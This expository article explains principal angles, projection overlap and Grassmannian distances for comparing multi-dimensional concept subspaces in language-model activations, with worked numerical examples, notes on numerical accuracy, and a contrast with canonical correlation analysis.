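# Principal angles and subspace overlap: comparing concepts that span several directions

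## Concepts that need more than one direction

Principal angles describe how two subspaces, such as two planes through the same point, lie relative to each other. Subspace overlap scores condense those angles into a single number. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks compute, use both to check whether a network represents a concept in the same way at two layers, in two contexts, or before and after further training. They need these tools because many concepts occupy a plane or a larger subspace inside a network, and the usual measure of similarity between two vectors gives wrong results for such concepts.

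### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of d numbers for every token, called an activation, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin in d-dimensional space. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and d is 4,096 in all three.

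Most language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds its output to the activation and leaves what was there in place. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Σ_k a_{ℓ,k} + m_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation after the layer, a_{ℓ,k} is the output of the k-th attention head (a component that brings in information from other tokens), and m_ℓ is the output of the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate: information that one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. A direction at layer 5 and a direction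 at layer 20 therefore live in the same coordinates, and it makes sense to ask whether they coincide. Two separately trained models have no such common coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues also argued that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Single coordinates should then have no special meaning, but in practice they do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attribute this to a detail of Adam, the optimiser that trains the models. This does not affect angles between subspaces, which stay the same when both subspaces rotate together.

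### From a line to a plane and beyond

A single direction represents a concept when moving the activation along one vector w changes the concept's value, and the dot product of w with the activation recovers that value. The simplest case is gender treated as two classes, where subtracting one class's average activation from the other's gives a single vector. Earlier work found single directions for the truth of a statement, latitude and longitude, and a person's year of birth or death. Findings like these led to the linear representation hypothesis, which in its older form held that every concept in a language model lies along a line.

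For concepts that each have a single direction, cosine similarity is the natural comparison. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Math, a language model with extra training on mathematics, the direction that separates odd from even numbers is at 88.8° to the direction of magnitude. The direction that separates primes from composites is at 68.8° to magnitude, which fits the fact that composites become more common as numbers grow.

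The days of the week do not fit on a line, because a line from Monday to Sunday puts these neighbouring days at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. On an ideal circle, day j has the coordinates cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7), which require two directions.

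Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could split in this way, but a circle does not, because its cosine coordinate fixes its sine coordinate up to sign. The circle is therefore not just two ordinary concepts added together. It is still linear in the weaker sense that it sits inside a low-dimensional subspace, and principal angles require only a subspace.

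Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the circle in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using sentences that named a clock time and a day as input to Llama 3.1 8B. The weekdays lay in one plane, where differences between days made up 96% of the variance, and clock time varied along an axis at 88° to that plane. But when the researchers moved an early-layer activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the model represents the days as seven separate states rather than as positions on a continuous circle. This matters little for comparing subspaces, because seven points on a circle span the same plane as the full circle.

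Days and months may need more than two directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports structure beyond a flat circle for both, and for months it shows a clear ripple along a third axis.

Concepts without a natural order can need many more directions. *Context Is King* (2026) summarises earlier work in which categories form the corners of simplices and other polytopes. Three equally distant points need a plane, and four need three dimensions. In general, the averages of n classes span at most n − 1 dimensions once their common mean is subtracted, so ten digits can take up nine directions. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) studied short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. By the same count, gender needs one direction and profession up to 27. Across the arithmetic concepts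 that Kumar and colleagues could decode, the median was nine directions and the maximum 199.

### The linear algebra in one small example

Suppose activation space has three dimensions and a concept has four values. After we subtract the common mean, the average activations for the four values are (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0).

The span of these vectors is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling and adding them, which here is every vector of the form (x, y, 0). The rank is the number of independent directions, which is two here because two of the four vectors are the other two with the sign reversed. A concept subspace is the span of the directions along which activations vary with the concept's value, as estimated by a stated method.

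An orthonormal basis for a subspace is a set of vectors that span it, each of length one and at right angles to the others. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) form an orthonormal basis for the plane of vectors whose third coordinate is zero. The basis vectors are the columns of a d × k matrix U, where d is the dimension of the full space and k is the rank of the subspace. The projector P = UUᵀ maps any vector to its component inside the subspace. In the example, it maps (3, 1, 5) to (3, 1, 0), and applying it again leaves the result unchanged.

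The covariance matrix has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates off the diagonal. For the four averages, the first coordinate has variance (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2, the second has variance 0.5, and the third has variance 0. All the off-diagonal entries are zero.

In practice, an orthonormal basis usually comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix M as AΣBᵀ. A and B have orthonormal columns, and Σ is diagonal, with the non-negative singular values in descending order. With the four averages as the rows of M, the singular values are √8 ≈ 2.83, √2 ≈ 1.41 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the rank is 2, and the matching two columns of B form the basis. Squaring the singular values and dividing by four gives the variances along these columns, 2 and 0.5.

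Real activations are noisy, so the last singular value would be small but not zero, and researchers have to choose a cut-off. Kumar and colleagues stack the average activation for each value of a concept, weight each average by its number of examples, and take the SVD. They then shuffle the labels 1,000 times and keep only the directions whose singular values exceed the 99th percentile of those from the shuffled data.

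### Why cosine similarity fails

A plane has infinitely many orthonormal bases. For example, the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) of U span the same plane as the columns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0) of V, which are the columns of U rotated by 45 degrees within the plane. Comparing first with first and second with second still gives a cosine of 0.71 each time, which looks like a partial match. Other pairings do not help, because all four cosines between the two bases have size 0.71.

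Other rotations give other numbers, and a plane that really is different can produce the same average:

| Second subspace | First pair | Second pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane, basis rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Same plane, basis rotated by 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same plane, basis rotated by 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plane that shares only one line with the first | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

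An average of 0.50 can therefore occur both when the planes are identical and when they share only a line. Comparing the subspaces themselves removes this ambiguity. In the 45-degree case, the projectors UUᵀ and VVᵀ are equal, and both singular values of UᵀV, which are the cosines of the principal angles, equal 1.

This is a practical problem, and weekdays are close to the worst case. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, against 51.4° for an evenly spaced ring. On an even ring the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so a little noise determines which pair of axes the SVD returns. Two layers could hold exactly the same weekday plane and still yield bases at any angle to each other.

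### Four meanings of "shared"

The statement that two layers or two tasks share a concept can mean any of the following:

1. Coincidence: the two spans are the same subspace.
2. Containment: one span lies inside the other.
3. Arrangement: the concept's values sit in the same pattern relative to each other, possibly inside different spans.
4. Common use: the model computes with both in the same way.

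Principal angles can show whether two subspaces coincide or one contains the other. If every principal angle is zero, subspaces of equal dimension are identical, and if their dimensions differ, the larger contains the smaller. The angles cannot show how representations are arranged within each subspace or whether the model uses the two subspaces in the same way.

One quantity's subspace can lie inside another's because of the arithmetic that relates them and the way the subspaces are estimated, whatever the model does with either quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines the last digit of the answer. The average activation for answers that end in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the activations for the products 1, 21 and 81. A weighted average always lies in the span of the vectors it combines, so, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the subspace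 for the last digit must lie within the span for the product.

A concept's values can keep the same arrangement even when they span different subspaces. Hu and colleagues compared the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks such as counting, ordering and addition. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task typically captured less than 0.2 of the variance in another. They then used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and scales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010 across the models they tested, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the number labels. Correlations between the best-matching combinations of directions were also high, typically 0.80 to 0.90, but searching for the best match tends to produce high correlations, so the Procrustes result, with its shuffled baseline, is stronger evidence. Subspaces can also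 match when the arrangements differ. If one layer placed the weekdays around a circle in calendar order and another placed them around the same circle in scrambled order, every principal angle would be zero despite the different order.

When principal angles are used to compare models, it matters which subspaces the angles are between. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measures how context shifts roughly a thousand words in each model. Because the models have no activation space in common, it computes the angles in a space with one axis per word. Small angles in that space show that the shifts are arranged similarly across words in the two models.

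Showing that a model uses the same subspace in two places requires an experiment on its computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The months lie on a circle at the token that names the month, but at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs, it adds them as ordinary numbers (6 + 8 = 14) and only later turns the sum into February. The researchers tested this by patching, which means copying part of the activation from one prompt into another. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Patching in the other direction produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Engels and colleagues had already shown that intervening on the circles changes answers to such questions. The two results are compatible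 if the circle supplies the input month and the addition takes place elsewhere. Measuring the angles between the circles at two layers would not have revealed that separation.

Xu and colleagues tested common use across contexts more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 70B different sets of worked examples, had it name objects from descriptions, and estimated a concept subspace for each set. They then learned a rotation from one subspace's coordinates to another's and applied it to the difference between two concepts. Adding the rotated difference shifted the model's answer towards the new concept almost as strongly as a patch within a single context. The learned rotation can align two subspaces at any angle to each other, so this kind of transfer could succeed even where the overlap is low.

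## Principal angles and how to compute them

To find the principal angles between two subspaces, take the span of U and the span of V and look for the unit vector in each that lie closest together. The angle between these two vectors is the first principal angle, θ_1. Then repeat the search using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen, which gives θ_2, and continue until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The number of angles therefore equals the smaller of the two ranks. In symbols,

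cos θ_i = max uᵀv

where u ranges over unit vectors in span(U) orthogonal to u_1, …, u_{i−1}, and v ranges over unit vectors in span(V) orthogonal to v_1, …, v_{i−1}. The pair that reaches the maximum, u_i and v_i, are the i-th principal vectors.

Every principal angle lies between 0° and 90°, because a subspace that contains v also contains −v. Two single directions have one principal angle, and its cosine is the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

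Jordan's *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions* (1875) extended the angle between two lines or two planes to flat spaces of any dimension. Hotelling reached the same quantities through statistics in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936). He wanted to compare two sets of measurements, for instance people's scores on several mental tests and several physical measurements of the same people. His method finds the pair of weighted sums, one from each set, that correlate most strongly. It then removes that pair's influence and searches again. Björck and Golub's *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (1973) replaced the search with a single singular value decomposition, which is the computation used today.

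### Why the cosines are singular values

The proof rewrites the search in terms of the small matrix M = UᵀV, which has k rows and l columns.

1. Every vector in span(U) has the form Up, where p is a list of k coefficients. The columns of U are orthonormal, so Up has the same length as p. Likewise, every vector in span(V) has the form Vq, with the same length as q.
2. The dot product of the two vectors is (Up)ᵀ(Vq) = pᵀMq. The first principal angle therefore depends on how large pᵀMq can get when p and q have length one.
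3. Factor M as AΣBᵀ, with A and B square and orthogonal, and let p′ = Aᵀp and q′ = Bᵀq. These vectors also have length one, and pᵀMq = σ_1p′_1q′_1 + σ_2p′_2q′_2 + …, where σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … are the singular values.
4. For vectors of length one, the products |p′_iq′_i| add up to at most 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. No singular value exceeds σ_1, so the whole sum is at most σ_1. It equals σ_1 when p′ and q′ are both (1, 0, …, 0). Hence cos θ_1 = σ_1, and the principal vectors are U times the first column of A and V times the first column of B.
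5. Requiring the next vectors to be orthogonal to u_1 and v_1 sets p′_1 and q′_1 to zero. The σ_1 term disappears, and the argument in step 4 now gives a maximum of σ_2. Repeating it gives the remaining angles.

The principal angles are always unique, as Björck and Golub note, but the principal vectors are not if two singular values are equal, because several pairs of vectors then reach the same maximum. For example, if two layers have exactly the same weekday plane, both angles are zero and any direction in the plane can serve as the first principal vector.

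The factorisation also shows that u_i is orthogonal to every v_j except its partner v_i, so projecting u_i onto the second subspace gives v_i multiplied by cos θ_i. Comparing two nine-dimensional subspaces therefore reduces to nine separate comparisons, each between a u_i and its v_i.

### Two planes in four dimensions

Let the first plane have the basis (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and let the second have the basis (2, 1, 0, 2)/3 and (1, 2, 0, −2)/3. Both bases are orthonormal. The product UᵀV keeps only the first two coordinates of the second basis:

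M = [2/3 1/3; 1/3 2/3]

with a semicolon separating the rows. The four entries are the cosines between pairs of basis vectors. None is above 0.67, so a pairwise comparison would suggest that the planes have no direction in common.

Because M is symmetric and its diagonal entries are equal, its singular vectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1)/3. The singular values are therefore 1 and 1/3, so the principal angles are 0° and 70.5°.

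To get the principal vectors, combine the basis vectors in the same proportions:

| Pair | In the first plane | In the second plane | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | 0° |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | (1, −1, 0, 4)/(3√2) | 70.5° |

The planes share the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), which is not one of the four basis vectors. If these were a concept's subspaces at two layers, a difference between the concept's values along (1, 1, 0, 0) would lie in both. A difference along (1, −1, 0, 0) would keep only a third of its length when projected onto the second plane.

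Two distinct planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, but in four dimensions they can meet only at the origin. If the second basis is changed to (5, 2, 4, 6)/9 and (2, 5, 4, −6)/9, M has 5/9 on its diagonal and 2/9 off it, so the singular values are 7/9 and 1/3 and the angles are 38.9° and 70.5°. The second pair of principal vectors is unchanged. In the first pair, the vector in the second plane tilts towards the third coordinate axis and becomes (7, 7, 8, 0)/(9√2). The planes no longer share a direction, but the principal vectors show which directions are closest and how they differ.

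### Changing the basis and the rank

Any other orthonormal basis for the first subspace is UR for some orthogonal k × k matrix R, and any other basis for the second is VS. The matrix to factor is then

(UR)ᵀ(VS) = RᵀMS = (RᵀA)Σ(SᵀB)ᵀ

which is again a singular value decomposition, with the same Σ. The angles therefore do not depend on which basis the SVD happened to return. A rotation Q of the whole space also has no effect, since (QU)ᵀ(QV) = UᵀV. Stretching some coordinates more than others generally does change the angles, because it changes the inner product.

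When the ranks differ, M is rectangular and has as many singular values as the smaller rank. Comparing a one-dimensional gender subspace with a 27-dimensional profession subspace would give a single angle, whose cosine is the length of the gender direction's projection onto the profession subspace. The 26 remaining profession directions, orthogonal to that projection, are also orthogonal to the gender direction, but the list of angles omits them. The angles therefore measure how well the larger subspace covers the smaller one, and they can all be zero even when most of the larger subspace is unmatched.

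The number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012, *Angles between subspaces and their tangents*). If the ranks k and l add up to more than d, the subspaces must share at least k + l − d dimensions, so at least that many angles are zero whatever the subspaces represent.

In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a language model on new tasks without damaging its mathematical reasoning. They confined the changes to directions that the model's activations barely use while it reasons, and used principal angles to check how many examples they needed to find those directions. For most layers, the similarity between their estimate and a reference estimate from 4,096 examples largely levelled off beyond 512 examples.

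At the input to the first layer's attention in Qwen2.5-3B, these little-used directions made up 1,378 of 2,048 dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size share at least 708 dimensions, so more than half of the principal angles between them are zero regardless of the data.

Comparing the subspaces' orthogonal complements removes these forced zeros. The orthogonal complement of a subspace is the set of all vectors at right angles to it. Zhu and Knyazev state that two subspaces have the same nonzero angles as their complements. Here each complement is spanned by the 670 directions that the model uses heavily. Since 670 + 670 is less than 2,048, the complements' dimensions don't force them to share a direction.

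### The computation and its trap

In practice the calculation has three steps:

1. Put the vectors that span each subspace into the columns of a matrix, and orthonormalise each matrix to get U and V. Björck and Golub used the QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into orthonormal columns and a triangular matrix.
2. Take the SVD of UᵀV. The singular values are the cosines, and the columns of UA and VB are the principal vectors.
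3. Recompute the small angles from their sines.

It is easy to forget the first step, orthonormalizing each basis, and without it the computed "cosines" can exceed 1. For example, doubling the length of one class average leaves the span unchanged but doubles a row or column of the matrix product.

The third step is necessary because the cosine curve is almost flat near zero. For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so a rounding error of size ε in a cosine near 1 can produce an error of about √(2ε) in the angle. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the smallest nonzero angle an arccosine can give is 0.02°. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for storing language models, the largest number below 1 is 0.9961, and the smallest nonzero angle is about 5°.

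Björck and Golub demonstrated the effect on two 13-dimensional subspaces of 26-dimensional space that shared exactly one direction. For that direction, the computed cosine was 0.99999991, which corresponds to an angle of 0.024°, while the computed sine was 0.00000000.

The sines come from V − UM, which is V minus its projection onto the first subspace. Since (V − UM)ᵀ(V − UM) = I − MᵀM = B(I − ΣᵀΣ)Bᵀ, the singular values of V − UM are √(1 − σ_i²), the sines of the principal angles, when V has no more columns than U. A shared direction now gives a value near zero, where a small error in the sine causes an equally small error in the angle. The sine curve flattens near 90°, however, so arcsine loses precision for nearly orthogonal directions. *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) combines the two formulas, using sines for angles below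 45° and cosines above.

SciPy's *subspace_angles* follows their method. It lists the angles from largest to smallest, the reverse of the usual mathematical order, so θ_1, the angle for the best match, is the last entry rather than the first. It doesn't return the principal vectors. Knyazev's MATLAB code, *subspacea*, does, and Knyazev warns that MATLAB's own function still computes some angles inaccurately.

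For most comparisons of concepts, an error of 0.02° is far smaller than the uncertainty in the subspaces. It matters more when the expected angle is almost zero, such as when checking whether two programs return the same subspace or tracking a small drift between neighbouring training checkpoints.

Errors in the spanning vectors can be much more serious. Björck and Golub derived a bound that depends on each matrix's condition number κ, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. If the relative errors in the two matrices are ε_1 and ε_2, then, ignoring higher-order terms, each angle moves by at most

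√2 (ε_1κ_1 + ε_2κ_2)

radians. With errors of 1% and condition numbers of 2, that is 3.2°. With condition numbers of 50 it is 81°, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Large condition numbers arise when some of the spanning vectors are nearly combinations of the others. In that case Björck and Golub recommend using an SVD to discard the weakest directions before computing any angles, which means that someone has to choose the rank.

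### Canonical correlations measure something else

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), Hotelling's method for comparing two sets of measurements, uses the same mathematics as principal angles but in a different space. Suppose a researcher records activations for n examples at two layers and puts them into matrices X and Y, with one row per example and one column per coordinate. Each column is a vector with n entries. Once the researcher subtracts each column's mean, the correlation between two columns is the cosine of the angle between them.

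Hotelling searched for the weighted sums of X's columns and of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other. A weighted sum of a matrix's columns is a vector in its column space, so his search is the recursive definition of principal angles applied to the column spaces of X and Y. The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between these column spaces, which lie in sample space, where each axis is an example. The angles between concept subspaces are angles in activation space, where each axis is a coordinate of the residual stream.

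Canonical correlation and principal angles can give very different results. Let four examples have the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 for some quantity. One layer encodes the value along (1, 0), so its activations are (3, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, 0). Another encodes it along (0, 1), so its activations are (0, 3), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −3). The values match on every example, so the canonical correlation is 1, but the principal angle between the two directions is 90°.

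The same holds for larger subspaces. Let Z be a matrix with the concept's coordinates for each example, and let X = ZUᵀ and Y = ZVᵀ, where UᵀV = 0. If Z has full column rank, the column spaces of X and Y both equal that of Z, so every canonical correlation is 1. But in activation space, every principal angle between the column spaces of U and V is 90°. Hu and colleagues' results on numbers fit this pattern, since captured variance between tasks was low but canonical correlations were high.

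The opposite can also happen. If a sentence names two weekdays chosen independently, a model could represent both in the same plane, each at its own token. The principal angles in activation space would then be zero, and the canonical correlations would also be zero, apart from sampling error.

CCA is also unaffected by more transformations than activation-space angles are. Hotelling looked for relations that stay the same under any invertible linear change within either set of measurements, so rotating or stretching the activations at one layer leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. This makes CCA suitable for comparing models that have no coordinates in common, but it means CCA cannot show whether two layers use the same directions.

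Too few examples can also produce high canonical correlations. Subtracting the mean leaves n − 1 dimensions in sample space, and the rule about large subspaces applies there too. If the examples are the nine numbers from 1 to 9, keeping five independent directions from each of two tasks would put two five-dimensional subspaces in an eight-dimensional space, so at least two canonical correlations would equal exactly 1. With 8,000 examples and 4,096 independent coordinates at each of two layers, at least 193 canonical correlations would equal exactly 1, even if the activations were random numbers.

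## Distances and overlap scores built from the angles

Comparing two nine-dimensional subspaces gives nine principal angles, which most papers condense into one number. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert Varieties and Distances Between Subspaces of Different Dimensions*, show that for subspaces of equal dimension, any distance that stays the same when both subspaces rotate together must be a function of the principal angles. The usual distances and overlap scores therefore differ only in how they combine these angles, but two pairs of subspaces can still tie on one score and differ widely on another.

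### Distances and averages

The k-dimensional subspaces of d-dimensional space are the points of a curved space, the Grassmannian. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between two of these points:

(θ_1² + θ_2² + … + θ_k²)^½

with the angles in radians. Squaring gives large angles more weight, so one angle of 90° contributes as much as nine angles of 30°. The distance does not depend on d, since adding empty coordinates to the activation space leaves every angle unchanged.

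The chordal distance replaces each angle with its sine:

(sin²θ_1 + sin²θ_2 + … + sin²θ_k)^½

For small angles, the chordal distance almost equals the geodesic distance. The sine curve flattens near 90°, so the chordal distance barely changes when an angle increases from 80° (sine 0.985) to 90° (sine 1).

The largest angle, θ_k, depends only on the worst-matched direction, and the smallest, θ_1, only on the best-matched one. The smallest angle is zero whenever two subspaces share a line, even if they differ in every other direction, so Ye and Lim leave it out of their table of distances.

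The Binet–Cauchy distance multiplies the squared cosines:

(1 − cos²θ_1 · cos²θ_2 · … · cos²θ_k)^½

In *Random features for Grassmannian kernel approximation with bounded rank-one projections*, Delogne and Jacques (2026) treat the columns of V as the edges of a unit cube and interpret the product as the squared volume of the cube's projection onto the span of U. If any angle is a right angle, the projection has zero volume and the distance is at its maximum of 1, whatever the other angles are. Many small angles can also add up to a large distance. If every angle is 10°, the distance is 0.24 for planes but 0.75 for 27-dimensional subspaces.

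The angles can also be summarized by their mean, which gives every degree the same weight, or their median, which depends only on the middle of the sorted list. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports median angles between layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The subspaces come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many candidate features, or latents. For 100 randomly chosen latents per layer, excluding those active on many tokens, the median was near 90°, so at least half of the directions were unmatched. If the latents span 100 dimensions, up to 49 directions could be identical at both layers without changing the median.

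The mean cosine, (cos θ_1 + … + cos θ_k)/k, is the average cosine between corresponding basis vectors after both bases are rotated within their subspaces to match as closely as possible. The Procrustes distance in Ye and Lim's table is the gap that remains between the two bases after this rotation. Its square is 2k − 2(cos θ_1 + … + cos θ_k), so it contains the same information as the mean cosine.

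### Projection overlap

Projection overlap is the average squared cosine, with the smaller rank as the divisor:

(cos²θ_1 + … + cos²θ_r)/r, where r = min(k, l)

We can compute it without finding the angles. Let M = UᵀV, and let ‖M‖_F² be the sum of the squared entries of M.

1. This sum equals tr(MᵀM), where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.
2. Substituting for M gives tr(VᵀUUᵀV). Moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves the trace unchanged, so this equals tr(UUᵀVVᵀ), which is tr(P_U P_V).
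3. With the singular value decomposition M = AΣBᵀ, the matrix MᵀM is BΣᵀΣBᵀ, and its trace is the sum of the squared singular values. These are the squared cosines of the principal angles.

Therefore

‖UᵀV‖_F² = tr(P_U P_V) = Σcos²θ_i

The entries of UᵀV depend on the choice of basis, but the sum of their squares does not. For a single plane with two bases 45° apart, all four entries have size 0.71. Their squares add up to 2, so the overlap is 1, as it should be for identical planes. In the four-dimensional example with entries of 2/3 and 1/3, the squares add up to 10/9, as do the squares of the singular values 1 and 1/3, so the overlap is 0.56.

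The chordal distance follows from the same algebra. Expanding the squared difference between the projectors gives

‖P_U − P_V‖_F² = k + l − 2Σcos²θ_i

When both subspaces have rank k, ‖P_U − P_V‖_F² equals 2Σsin²θ_i, so the chordal distance is ‖P_U − P_V‖_F/√2. The square of the chordal distance is k(1 − overlap), so if k is known, either the distance or the overlap can be computed from the other.

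Projection overlap is also the average share of an activation vector's squared length that remains when the vector is projected from the smaller subspace onto the larger one. This average treats every direction in the smaller subspace as equally likely, so it does not account for real activations varying more along some directions than others.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use the sum of squared cosines without dividing it. They point out that this sum counts the vectors the two subspaces have in common if both take their basis vectors from one orthonormal set. In other cases it does not count shared directions. For example, if both principal angles between two planes are 45°, the squared cosines add up to 1, although the planes meet only at the origin.

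Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether the projection score identifies attention heads that work together. Each head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional residual stream. Earlier work had labelled 36 of the model's 144 heads as helping it complete a sentence with the right person's name. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by similarity and measured how well the ranking found the labelled heads, with 1 being perfect. Across three types of connection, the projection score averaged 0.395, while the older Composition Score, which counts directions with large weights more heavily, averaged 0.265. No single score was best for every type of connection. For the type where the later head reads the content it will pass on, a similarity based on Procrustes distance scored 0.428 and the projection score 0.289.

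### Two pairs of planes with the same overlap

Let U span the first two coordinates of four-dimensional space. Compare it with two other planes:

- The plane with basis (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) shares one direction with U and is otherwise orthogonal to it. The angles are 0° and 90°.
- The plane with basis (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2 shares no direction with U but tilts away from it evenly. The angles are 45° and 45°.

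| Summary | Formula | 0° and 90° | 45° and 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection overlap | Σcos²θ_i / k | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chordal distance | (Σsin²θ_i)^½ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean angle, median angle | Σθ_i / k, middle value | 45° | 45° |
| Geodesic distance | (Σθ_i²)^½ | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Binet–Cauchy distance | (1 − Πcos²θ_i)^½ | 1 | 0.87 |
| Mean cosine | Σcos θ_i / k | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Smallest angle | θ_1 | 0° | 45° |
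| Largest angle | θ_k | 90° | 45° |

The pair at 0° and 90° is closer when measured by the smallest angle, but the evenly tilted pair is closer when measured by the largest angle, the geodesic distance, the Binet–Cauchy distance or the mean cosine. The remaining summaries have the same value for both pairs.

Suppose a layer arranges the seven days of the week in a ring in one of these planes, and we project that ring onto U. Half of the variance survives whether the angles are 0° and 90° or 45° and 45°, but the effect on the concept is substantially different. With angles of 0° and 90°, the ring collapses onto a line, and if the line runs through one of the days, the other six coincide in pairs. With angles of 45° and 45°, the ring shrinks to 71% of its radius, and all seven days stay distinct and in order.

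The tie extends to any two angles that add up to 90°, such as 10° and 80° or 30° and 60°, because their squared cosines add up to 1. *Keep It CALM* (2026), which compares subspaces of text embeddings in image generators, reports both the mean angle and the projection overlap. For two planes whose angles add up to 90°, the overlap gives no information beyond the mean angle.

An average can hide even more at higher ranks. Two 50-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal have an overlap of 0.02. If they share 49 directions and are orthogonal in the last, the overlap is 0.98.

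Overlap is least ambiguous when it is exactly 0 or 1. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that combined five independent hidden processes, and asked whether the models kept the processes in orthogonal subspaces. The score suits this question because an overlap of 0 requires every angle to be 90°. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two principal components of each subspace, which matches the two dimensions per process that the researchers' theory predicted.

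They also counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance. The separate counts for the five processes summed to 14, while all five together needed 12, which they took as a sign of approximate orthogonality. This test is much weaker than the overlap score, because the separate counts can sum to the joint count even when the subspaces are far from orthogonal. For example, if two planes have equal variance in every direction and the same angle between both pairs of principal vectors, capturing 95% of their combined variance takes all four dimensions until that angle falls to about 37°.

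### Subspaces of different rank

Subspaces of different rank are points of different Grassmannians, so no path connects them and the geodesic distance is undefined. Ye and Lim considered two ways to define one when k is less than l:

- Find the k-dimensional subspace inside the larger subspace that is nearest to the smaller one, and measure the distance between those two.
- Find the l-dimensional subspace containing the smaller one that is nearest to the larger one, and measure that distance.

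They proved that both give the same value, (θ_1² + … + θ_k²)^½. Inside the larger subspace, the nearest match to the smaller one is the span of v_1, …, v_k. No other choice is closer, because removing directions from the larger subspace cannot raise any singular value of UᵀV, and so cannot reduce any angle. The other construction combines u_1, …, u_k with the directions of the larger subspace that have no partner. These added directions match exactly, so they contribute nothing to the distance. Replacing both subspaces with their orthogonal complements, which have the same nonzero angles, turns one problem into the other and completes the proof. The result also holds for the chordal distance, the Binet–Cauchy distance and the largest angle.

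If one subspace contains the other, all these distances are zero. This happened in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), which tested how well a small ensemble of weather-model runs recovers the subspace of a 50-member ensemble. The small ensembles were subsets of the large one, so their subspaces lay inside its subspace and every angle was zero. The researchers therefore compared only the four leading directions of each ensemble. These angles shrank as the small ensembles grew, but showed no sign of converging.

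A distance that is zero for nested subspaces is not a metric. In a metric, different objects are always some distance apart, and a detour through a third object is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). For example, two perpendicular lines in a plane are each at distance zero from the plane, so the route from one line to the other through the plane has length zero, but the direct distance between the lines is 1.57. Clustering methods that rely on the triangle inequality can fail on such distances.

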